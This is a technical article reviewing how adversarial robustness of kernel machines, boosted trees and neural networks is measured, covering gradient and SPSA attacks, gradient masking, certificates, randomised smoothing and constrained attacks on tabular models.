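They ran two gradient attacks on each model: PGD with 100 steps of ε/10, and AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. They reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. These settings are reasonable for a neural network, and much better than the ten short steps that Rajhans and Khawarey used.

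Taking the lower of two accuracies is a weaker test than counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. Suppose PGD fools a model on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and AutoPGD fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. The accuracy is 70% under each attack, but both attacks fail on only 50% of the images. The difference is probably small in this study, because both attacks follow the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss and will tend to fail on the same images.

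### What the gradient attacks found

The table gives accuracy under PGD for the models whose results the paper lists in full.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, ε = 12/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, ε = 12/255 | KMNIST, ε = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 30.7% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 9.0% | 95.5% | 80.2% | 57.6% |
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 82.5% | 69.5% |
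| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 63.7% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 62.6% |
| Support vector machine, Laplacian | 90.0% | 55.2% | 90.5% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 89.6% | 32.5% | 93.1% | 74.4% | 49.5% |

On FashionMNIST the kernel machines are far ahead. LeNet's true robust accuracy at 12/255 is at most 9.0%, so PGD would have to overstate the Laplacian kernel machines' accuracy by more than 40 points for them to be less robust than LeNet. On KMNIST the order depends on the budget. WideResNet has the highest accuracy at 12/255 but the lowest at 20/255. At 20/255 the Laplacian kernel machines have the highest accuracy, and the Gaussian support vector machine is still behind LeNet.

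The most striking result is on KMNIST at ε = 40/255, where an attack may change each pixel by about 16% of its range. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while a LeNet trained on adversarial examples kept 28.0%, a fully connected network trained the same way kept 20.1%, and Gaussian kernel ridge regression kept 12.5%. The networks had trained against a budget of only 16/255, so this attack was much stronger than those they had trained on. But the gap between the two kernel methods needs a different explanation, since both use a Gaussian kernel and neither had adversarial training.

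The advantage was smaller or absent on other data. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five tasks by up to about 4 points, but LeNet did as well or better. On the tabular data, Yadav and colleagues used an attack designed to keep every record valid, and the network was clearly more robust on the Adult income dataset. They report that kernel machines were more robust on the other two datasets, phishing and bank marketing. This holds for at least one of the two kernel methods on each dataset, but not for both. On phishing at ε = 0.01, for example, the network kept 42.0% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for kernel ridge regression and 63.5% for a recursive feature machine, which is a kernel machine that learns which features matter.

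Those tabular accuracies count only the altered records that satisfy the validity rules, so each model may be scored on a different set of records. This probably explains why the network's accuracy on the bank data rose from 87.8% before the attack to 90.3% partway through it.

### Measuring the distance for each image by bisection

Images could differ widely in robustness even when accuracy under attack is high, so Yadav and colleagues also estimated the minimal adversarial distance of individual images. For 388 random FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which an attack succeeded.

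Bisection finds that budget by repeatedly halving an interval. If AutoPGD fools the model at a budget of 0.16, the search tries 0.08. If the attack fails there, the search tries 0.12, and so on until the interval is very narrow.

The paper gives these distances only as ratios between models. For the median FashionMNIST image, the distance for kernel logistic regression was larger than for the adversarially trained fully connected network and LeNet. On KMNIST, with 423 images, it was nearly twice as large. Adversarially trained kernel logistic regression had the largest distances. Kernel ridge regression, without adversarial training, was harder to fool than the ordinary fully connected network on most FashionMNIST images.

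But bisection treats a failed attack as if it proved that no adversarial example exists. If the true distance is 0.05 and the attack misses it at a budget of 0.08, the search discards everything below 0.08 and returns a larger number. Each estimated distance is therefore an upper bound. Write $r_K$ and $r_N$ for the true distances of the kernel machine and the network, and $c_K$ and $c_N$ for the factors by which the attack overestimates them. The study measures

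$$\frac{c_K\, r_K}{c_N\, r_N} = \frac{r_K}{r_N} \times \frac{c_K}{c_N}.$$

A ratio of 2 could mean that the kernel machine is twice as robust, or that the two models are equally robust and the factor by which the attack overestimates distance is twice as large for the kernel machine. On tree ensembles, this factor differed between models by more than that. Yadav and colleagues infer from the ratios that the robustness of kernel machines is probably a property of individual inputs. The ratios show that the advantage is not confined to a few images, but they cannot confirm that the attack worked because they come from the same kind of attack as the accuracies.

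### Gradient masking and the usual checks for it

Doubts about gradient attacks became prominent in 2018, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine neural network defences from one major conference that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking, and the researchers developed attacks that got around it.

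The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three forms of the problem. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the model contains a non-differentiable step. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the network or its input. Exploding and vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input.

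Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with access;
- an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs;
- random perturbations find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these is a sign that the attack is failing. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes comparing attacks with and without gradients as the typical method. A model that shows none of the five signs may still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

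Another safeguard is to use several different attacks, as AutoAttack does with four. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give two reasons for combining them: some attacks fail badly on certain models while at least one of the others works well, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs.

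Yadav and colleagues say they used AutoAttack, but they ran only APGD-CE, the version of AutoPGD that follows the cross-entropy loss. They describe this as the standard in benchmarks such as RobustBench. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard reports accuracy under all four AutoAttack attacks. Yadav and colleagues therefore left out Square Attack, the only one that uses no gradients, and APGD-DLR, a version of AutoPGD with a different loss.

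The choice of loss could matter for kernel logistic regression. Cross-entropy loss is almost flat when a model is very confident, which may also have weakened the attacks on logistic regression in CARE. APGD-DLR avoids this problem because its loss compares the class scores with one another and does not change when they are all multiplied by the same number.

### How SPSA estimates a gradient

To check for masking, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the method with which Uesato and colleagues had broken a defence for neural networks. SPSA needs only the model's scores. It moves all the features at once by a small amount α, each up or down at random, and queries the model there and at the point in the opposite direction. If Δ is a list of random +1s and −1s, the estimate from $m$ such lists is

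$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta^{(j)},y) - L(x-\alpha\Delta^{(j)},y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta^{(j)}.$$

Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 in one feature and 1 in another. With Δ = (1, 1), the quotient is 3 + 1 = 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). With Δ = (1, −1), the quotient is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient. The attack then takes PGD steps with this average in place of the gradient.

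With hundreds of pixels, the estimate is much noisier. Yadav and colleagues used 16 random lists per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. By a rough calculation, if all 784 pixels have slopes of the same size, an estimate from 16 lists has the right direction for a given pixel about 56% of the time, and one from 32 lists about 58%. The attack still makes progress because the errors partly cancel over many steps, but most of each step is wasted.

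### What SPSA exposed

The table compares PGD with SPSA on KMNIST at ε = 40/255.

| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature classifier, Laplacian | 71.2% | 8.1% |
| Kernel logistic regression, Laplacian | 12.5% | 42.7% |
| Support vector machine, Laplacian | 11.4% | 69.2% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 3.9% | 58.9% |

PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the Laplacian random feature classifier by at least 63 percentage points. At most 8.1% of the classifier's predictions were robust, but a study that used only gradient attacks would have ranked it far above the adversarially trained LeNet, which kept 28.0%. Even at the small budget of 8/255, PGD left the classifier with 84.6% accuracy, while SPSA left it with 30.1%.

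Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the enormous frequencies that the Cauchy distribution produces. A high-frequency wave can have a steep slope even if it hardly changes the score. Consider a model with one feature and the score

$$0.1 - x + 0.001\cos(10{,}000\,x),$$

which predicts class 0 when the score is positive. The class changes near $x = 0.1$, and the wave never shifts the score by more than 0.001. But the wave's slope can be as large as 10, while the slope of the underlying trend is only −1. At about 47% of positions the total slope is positive, so a gradient attack moves the input away from the boundary. PGD then takes correct steps only slightly more often than wrong ones.

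SPSA with α = 0.001 compares two points that are more than three wavelengths apart, so the wave mostly cancels. Its estimated slope lies between −1.54 and −0.46 everywhere, so the attack always moves towards the boundary. PGD's gradient was correct, but it described the loss over a distance far smaller than the attack's steps.

Gaussian random feature classifiers did not show this effect. On FashionMNIST at 8/255, for instance, one had 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues suggest that these models also contain some large frequencies, but that PGD can recover over several steps.

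### Does the 73.4% survive the check?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that masking occurs only in the Laplacian random feature classifiers, because SPSA was weaker than PGD on every other model they checked. Their appendix compares the two attacks on Gaussian kernel logistic regression for FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not for KMNIST, so there is no published SPSA result to support the 73.4%.

On the other two datasets, PGD was the stronger attack at the largest budget listed for this model. It left 35.1% accuracy on FashionMNIST, compared with 43.3% for SPSA, and 65.2% on QMNIST, compared with 82.3%. An adversarially trained version of the model did have an SPSA test on KMNIST, and PGD was again stronger at every budget. These results don't suggest masking, but they come from models trained on different data or with a different method.

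SPSA was also too weak to rule out masking on the other models. A lower accuracy under PGD shows only that PGD missed fewer adversarial examples than SPSA did. On the Laplacian support vector machine, SPSA overestimated robust accuracy by at least 57.9 points. If SPSA is that far off on another model, PGD could overestimate robust accuracy by 50 points there and still give a lower figure than SPSA. SPSA detected the masking on the random feature classifier because the masking was so severe.

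The 73.4% is also far above the results for the other kernel machines trained without adversarial examples, whose reported figures on KMNIST at this budget are all below 17%. The Laplacian random feature classifier had a score close to 73.4% under PGD, but its apparent robustness proved false. However, the adversarially trained version of the logistic model also scored in this range, with 77.6% and 66.6% under PGD at the two largest budgets listed. The 73.4% may therefore be right, and the logistic loss or a different length scale could have produced a truly more robust model. Logistic loss also did better at large budgets on FashionMNIST.

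The accuracies reported for the Gaussian support vector machine on KMNIST at 40/255 also differ without explanation. The main text gives 16.2%, and the appendix gives 3.9% under PGD. If both figures describe the same model, the main text should have reported at most 3.9%, because the rule was to report the lower accuracy. The figures may instead describe models with different settings.

### Why a short length scale is hard to interpret

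The length scale can change both a kernel machine's robustness and how well an attack works on it. Suppose a Gaussian kernel machine has two training points, class A at 0 and class B at 1, and predicts class A when the score $K(x,0) - K(x,1)$ is positive. The boundary is at 0.5 for every length scale, so an input at −0.1 has a minimal adversarial distance of 0.6.

With σ = 1, the score's slope at −0.1 is about −0.5. A gradient attack therefore raises $x$ to lower the score, and with a budget of 0.7 it reaches 0.6 and changes the class. With σ = 0.1, the slope is about +6.1. The training point at 0 is so close that it determines almost the entire score, so the attack lowers the score fastest by moving left, away from that point. It ends at −0.8, where the model still predicts class A. The two models are equally robust, but the attack fails on the one with the short length scale.

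SPSA with α = 0.001 estimates the same slope, so it makes the same mistake and moves left. At −0.8 the slope has shrunk to about $10^{-12}$, too small to show up as a difference between two losses in 32-bit arithmetic, so SPSA can no longer estimate a direction. Random restarts would help, since 43% of the starting points within the budget lead to the boundary. A label-only attack that starts at class B's training point and halves the distance to the input would also find the boundary, but Yadav and colleagues do not list one. They report that repeating their attacks with other random seeds hardly changed the average accuracy. This is some evidence that their results did not depend on a lucky or unlucky starting point, but it is not the same as keeping the worst result for each image over many restarts.

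Distances between images are large enough for this to matter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two 28 × 28 images that differ by 0.3 in every pixel are 8.4 apart in ℓ2. The Gaussian kernel gives them a similarity of 0.11 with σ = 4, but about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ with σ = 1. The study's search over length scales for kernel logistic regression (0.5, 1, 2 and 4) covers both situations.

In the study's tests on kernel ridge regression, shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian kernel more accurate under strong attacks, though often with somewhat lower clean accuracy. Results for the Gaussian kernel varied more between datasets. Han and Rubinstein (2018) had found a similar effect in nonlinear support vector machines, which became significantly more robust to gradient-descent attacks when the kernel's smoothness was reduced by a carefully chosen amount. They were examining whether gradient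 descent is an adequate attack, and their result could mean either that the models became harder to fool or only that the attack became less effective.

Earlier evidence on the robustness of kernel machines is less favourable. Wang (2021) found in the thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues say that Gaussian kernel machines are robust when properly tuned. Tuning could explain why the two findings differ, but tuning the length scale is also the step most likely to weaken the attacks.

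### The researchers' caveat and their reply

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and may therefore overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely, because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces on which gradient attacks work well.

Gradient attacks can fail even on smooth models. The Gaussian kernel machine with σ = 0.1 is smooth everywhere, yet its gradient still led the attack in the wrong direction. The argument from smoothness is even weaker for the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp point at every training example. The study also found that smoother kernels had lower accuracy under PGD on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN. If gradient attacks work best on smooth losses, as the reply assumes, the less smooth kernels could have scored higher partly because the attacks on them were weaker.

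The case for kernel machines is best supported on FashionMNIST, where the Laplacian models lead ordinary networks by more than 40 points and SPSA attacks found no sign of masking. The claim that Gaussian kernel logistic regression is more robust than adversarially trained networks on KMNIST needs further tests, all on the kernel machine, because it appears to be ahead. At 40/255, the order would reverse if stronger attacks lowered the kernel machine's accuracy by more than 45.4 points and left LeNet's at 28.0%.

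Further tests could start with SPSA using more random directions and several values of α, the three parts of AutoAttack that the study left out, and a label-only attack. The quickest test would reuse the altered KMNIST images that PGD has already produced against Gaussian kernel ridge regression. Those images fool that model on most of the test set, and the logistic model uses the same kind of kernel. Testing the logistic model on them would take one prediction per image. If its accuracy fell well below 73.4%, PGD must have missed adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

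## Comparing guaranteed robustness instead of attack results

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that an input is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained boosted trees whose robustness is easy to prove and compared them with neural networks also trained for provable robustness. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, the trees' true robust accuracy was 87.5%. One of the networks had certificates for 92.0% of the test images, so it is more robust than the trees, regardless of the attacks tried on either model.

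### One small problem for each feature

A decision stump is a tree with a single split. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many stumps, and the sign of the total, $F(x)$, determines the class. The correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, so the ensemble is right when $yF(x)$ is positive. Certifying an input requires finding the lowest value of $yF(x+\delta)$ over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget and checking that it is positive.

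Each stump tests one feature, so all the stumps that test feature $k$ add up to a step function $F_k$ of that feature alone. An ℓ∞ budget also limits each feature separately: a large change to one feature leaves just as much room to change the others. The worst case therefore splits into one problem per feature:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_{k} \; \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} yF_k(x_k+\delta_k).$$

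Each $F_k$ is constant between thresholds, so we only need to try one value from each interval that the perturbation can reach. If each of 784 pixels has four thresholds within reach, there are $5^{784}$ combinations of intervals but only 3,920 values to try, because each pixel can be handled separately. An ℓ2 budget is shared across features, so they can no longer be handled separately.

Suppose an ensemble has three stumps, the input is (0.5, 0.4), the correct label is +1 and ε is 0.1.

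| Stump | Test | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First feature at least 0.45 | +1 | −1 |
| B | First feature at least 0.55 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C | Second feature at least 0.35 | +1 | +0.5 |

The unaltered input scores 3. The attacker can move the first feature from 0.4 to 0.6. Stumps A and B together give 0 below 0.45, 2 between 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.5 from 0.55 upwards, so their lowest combined output is 0. The second feature can range from 0.3 to 0.5, where the lowest output of C is 0.5. The worst possible score is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the input is robust.

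This method gives the true robust accuracy of a stump ensemble, so the attack gap is zero. For one ensemble that tells a "2" from a "6", Andriushchenko and Hein needed 48 milliseconds for all 1,990 test images, compared with 14.5 seconds for a mixed-integer solver.

### Why deeper trees get only a bound

A tree with two levels can test one feature and then another, so the most damaging change to the first feature may depend on the second. The ensemble is no longer a sum of one-feature functions. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the worst case for each tree separately, by checking every leaf within reach, and add up the results:

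$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_t y f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_t \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the input is certainly robust. If it is not, the input may or may not be robust.

Taken separately, the three stumps' worst outputs are −1, −0.5 and +0.5. These add up to −1, so this method gives no certificate, even though the input is robust. Stump A outputs −1 only when the first feature is below 0.45, and stump B outputs −0.5 only when that feature is at least 0.55, so no input can produce both outputs.

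Restricting the ensemble can remove such conflicts. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than 2ε apart. An attacker can then exploit each feature in at most one tree, so a single attack can combine the trees' separate worst cases, and verification takes polynomial time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosting. Stumps A and B do not form a large-spread ensemble, because their thresholds are only 0.1 apart and 2ε is 0.2.

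Andriushchenko and Hein kept ordinary tree shapes but chose the splits and leaf values to reduce the bound on the worst-case loss. On the "2 or 6" task, this moved nearly all the thresholds to between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 cannot move them across such a threshold. True robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 10.4% to 96.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The bound also became much tighter, certifying 95.9% of the images for the robust trees compared with none for the ordinary ones.

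### Certificates can produce the wrong order too

Attacks overstate robustness, while a loose certificate understates it because it can't prove that some robust inputs are robust. Andriushchenko and Hein measured both errors on ordinary boosted trees that classify digits as "1" or "5". The table gives the results at ε = 0.3, with the Cube attack.

| Tree depth | Number of trees | Certified by the bound | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
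|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 72 | 4.0% | 9.3% | 40.9% |
| 8 | 28 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 13.4% |

The models with the deepest trees have the highest certified accuracy, although they are the least robust. The number of trees probably explains this, since each additional tree adds a worst case that may be incompatible with the others. A study that compared only certified accuracies could therefore favour the model with the tightest certificate over a more robust one. The attack ranks the models correctly here, but it exaggerates the difference between depths 4 and 8, giving 27.5 points when the true difference is 1.9.

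### When two intervals settle the order

Certificates and attacks are more useful together. Write $L$ for certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. On the same inputs and at the same budget, true robust accuracy $R$ lies between $L$ and measured robust accuracy $M$. For two models,

$$L_A - M_B \;\le\; R_A - R_B \;\le\; M_A - L_B.$$

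Model A is certainly ahead if its certified accuracy exceeds model B's accuracy under attack.

Suppose model A has 62% certified accuracy and 70% under attack, model B has 40% and 55%, and model C has 50% and 66%. The intervals for A and B do not overlap, so A is ahead by 7 to 30 points. The intervals for A and C overlap, so the true difference could be anything from 4 points in C's favour to 20 in A's. To prove that A is ahead of C, a researcher must either certify more than 66% of A's inputs or find an attack that leaves C's accuracy below 62%. A stronger attack on A or a tighter certificate for C could only help to prove that C is ahead.

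### Boosted trees and certified networks

Many certificates for neural networks rely on interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then computes, layer by layer, the range each unit can reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the input is robust.

These ranges can be too wide for the same reason as the tree bound. Suppose two units both output $x$, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the computed range runs from −0.2 to 0.2.

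Andriushchenko and Hein took results for convolutional networks trained to be provably robust from papers led by Eric Wong, Kai Xiao, Francesco Croce, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Sven Gowal. The trees were up to 30 levels deep on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and up to 4 on CIFAR-10. The trees' robust test errors (100% minus robust accuracy) were 12.46% on MNIST, 23.17% on FashionMNIST and 74.69% on CIFAR-10. The table converts all the errors to accuracies.

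| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certain order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% | – |
| | Wong's network | 86.5% | 73.1% | 73.8% | Trees ahead |
| | Xiao's network | 97.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% | Undecided |
| | Gowal's network | 98.3% | 92.0% | 93.9% | Network ahead |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 85.9% | 76.8% | 76.8% | – |
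| | Wong's network | 78.3% | 65.5% | 68.4% | Trees ahead |
| | Croce's network | 85.5% | 69.3% | 73.4% | Trees ahead |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | 25.3% | – |
| | Xiao's network | 40.5% | 20.3% | 26.8% | Undecided |
| | Wong's network | 28.7% | 21.8% | – | Undecided |
| | Dvijotham's network | 40.6% | 29.2% | 32.3% | Network ahead |
| | Gowal's network | 49.5% | 32.0% | 34.8% | Network ahead |

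The trees are certainly ahead in three of the nine comparisons and certainly behind in three, and the other three are undecided. Wong's network has no attack result on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 28.7%, which is above the trees' 25.3%.

Andriushchenko and Hein write that their trees "systematically" outperform Xiao's networks. This is true of certified accuracy, but that figure is exact for the trees and only a lower bound for the networks. On MNIST, the trees' robust accuracy is 87.5%, while the network's could be anywhere from 80.7% to 92.1%. A tighter certificate for Xiao's network, or a stronger attack on it, might have shown which model is more robust.

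Exact search took 5.5 days for the MNIST trees and 3.3 days for the FashionMNIST trees, but it was not needed to show that the trees were more robust than three of the networks. The tree-by-tree bound took less than five seconds per dataset and certified 84.2% on MNIST and 74.1% on FashionMNIST, already higher than those networks' accuracy under attack. An attack that reduced the trees' accuracy below 92% would have been enough to prove that Gowal's network was more robust than the trees on MNIST.

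Making certification possible reduced the accuracy or flexibility of all these models, so the table does not show how ordinary XGBoost compares with an ordinary network. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that at large budgets, training for certificates constrains convolutional networks so heavily that they do about as well as trees that split on individual pixels. They consider their method mainly suitable for tabular data, but tested it on images because there were no established tabular benchmarks for robust networks.

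### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing needs neither the thresholds of a tree nor the layers of a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier that copes well with Gaussian noise into one with a guarantee in ℓ2. The new classifier $g$ returns the class that the original classifier $f$ chooses most often when noise is added to the input:

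$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the prediction of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Moving the input slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the class probabilities change slowly even if $f$ is discontinuous. In practice, one estimates $p$ from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

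The guarantee applies to $g$, not to $f$. Suppose $f$ is a tree that outputs class 1 when its single feature is between 0.50 and 0.52, and class 0 elsewhere. At 0.49 the tree predicts class 0, and a change of just over 0.01 causes an error. With σ = 0.1, about 92% of the noisy copies of 0.49 fall outside the band, so $g$ also predicts class 0, with a certified distance of 0.14. That is about 14 times the tree's minimal adversarial distance. $g$ predicts class 0 for every input, because the band is too narrow to contain most of the noisy copies of any input.

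Smoothing a random forest and a neural network and comparing their certificates would show which smoothed model had the larger guarantees, but those guarantees would not cover the original forest. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, computed the probabilities for stump ensembles exactly. This removes the sampling error and allows certificates that cover numerical and categorical features together, but these certificates also apply only to the smoothed ensemble.

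Other methods also certify a substitute model. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) builds a linear model from a forest and certifies that model, using a distance based on paths through the trees. The result does not show how large a change to the original features would fool the forest.

Guarantees are also hard to compare across norms. *CEAR* (2026), which combines several networks, certified 85% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, compared with 77% for standard smoothing. For 28 × 28 images, that radius guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.036. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison because it was competitive only for small ℓ∞ perturbations.

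### Certified trees and networks in 2025 and 2026

Certified networks have improved since 2019. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher while keeping the student's interval bounds narrow, then verified the student with branch and bound. It reached 94.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet, a network built so that its outputs cannot change by more than its input does, reached 40.4% on CIFAR-10. All three figures exceed the true robust accuracy of Andriushchenko and Hein's trees, although those trees date from 2019.

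The teacher and student are also a real example of both kinds of interval. The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the teacher's lower bound is effectively zero. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack left the teacher with 93.83% accuracy, just below the student's certified 93.98%, so the student is more robust, though the proven margin is small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's true value lies between 65.1% and 68.4%, while the teacher's could be anything up to 72.4%, so the order is unknown.

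The recent paper *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* verified tree ensembles exactly on six tabular datasets but included no networks. It set each perturbation budget so that about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions would be vulnerable, which makes its results hard to compare with those of image studies.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to certify both tree ensembles and neural networks on the same data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) comes closest. On intrusion data at ε = 0.2, its exact results for trees are higher than its results for networks under attack, which is enough to rank the trees as more robust.

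A study that certified both networks and tree ensembles would also need to train each model more than once. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation was 0.057% for accuracy and 28.9% for certified robustness. With that much variation, even a proven ranking of one trained network against one tree ensemble could reverse if the network were retrained with another seed.

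## Tabular foundation models and XGBoost under constrained attacks

Many recent comparisons of models for tabular data rely on attacks rather than certificates. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) compares two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with five deep networks, a random forest and XGBoost. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables. It classifies a new record by reading it together with labelled examples, called the context, without changing its weights. On credit data, the CAA attack reduced accuracy to 10.3% for XGBoost, 10.2% for TabICL and 9.0% for TabPFNv2. CAA consists of a gradient attack followed by an evolutionary search, but only the search ran on XGBoost.

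### Which records an attacker can create

Slightly altering a tabular record, unlike slightly altering a photograph, can produce a description of something that cannot exist. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the paper that introduced CAA, therefore adds four kinds of rule to the perturbation budget. The rules fix features that the attacker cannot change, set upper and lower limits on features, require some features to be whole numbers or categories, and enforce relationships between features. In phishing data, for example, a hostname cannot be longer than the whole web address.

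Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a gradient attack moves every feature by a tenth of its range. Income runs from 0 to 10,000 a month, debt payments from 0 to 5,000, the ratio of debt payments to income from 0 to 1, and the interest rate from 5% to 25%. The loan lasts either 36 or 60 months.

| Feature | Original | Gradient step | Valid record | Change, 0–1 scale | Change, standard deviations |
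|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | +0.10 | +0.5 |
| Monthly debt payments | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | −0.10 | −1.0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −1.5 |
| Interest rate, set by the lender | 12% | 10% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Loan term | 36 months | 38.4 months | 36 months | 0 | 0 |

The gradient step changes a rate that the applicant does not control, produces a loan term that does not exist, and sets the ratio to 0.15, although 500 divided by 5,000 is 0.10. Restoring the original rate and term and recalculating the ratio produces a valid record.

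These corrections can change whether the attack succeeds. If a tree approves loans when the ratio is below 0.12, the gradient step fails but the valid record succeeds. If another tree approves loans when the interest rate is below 11%, the gradient step succeeds, but only by changing the rate. Ignoring the rules can therefore make a model look more or less robust than it is, depending on which features it uses.

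Feature scaling, like the rules, affects which records an attack can use. On the 0–1 scale, the valid record is at an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.21$ from the original. If the standard deviations are 2,000 for income, 500 for debt payments and 0.1 for the ratio, the distance in standard deviations is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.87$. Djilani and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, so this record would be within the budget on the 0–1 scale but not when distance is measured in standard deviations.

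Scaling also determines whether an attacker can change a category. Datasets often store a category as one yes-or-no column per option, so switching options changes two columns by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.41. Unless those columns are rescaled, a budget of 0.5 rules out every switch, and a model that relies on categories will look robust for that reason alone.

### How CAA works

The gradient half of CAA, called CAPGD, adapts PGD to the rules. Each rule $\omega_i$ has a penalty, which is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. If the hostname has length $h$ and the address has length $u$, the penalty could be $\max(0, h-u)$. CAPGD then tries to maximise

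$$L(x,y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

so it looks for records that the model misclassifies and that break no rules. After each step, it brings the record back within the budget and recalculates any feature that a formula determines, such as the debt ratio. It starts with a large step and halves it when progress slows. By default it takes ten steps, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

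If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA runs its search half, MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. MOEVA repeatedly combines and alters candidate records, keeping those that best lower the model's probability for the correct class, stay close to the original record, and obey the rules. By default, it creates 100 candidates in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 per record. MOEVA needs only the model's output scores, so it can attack tree models.

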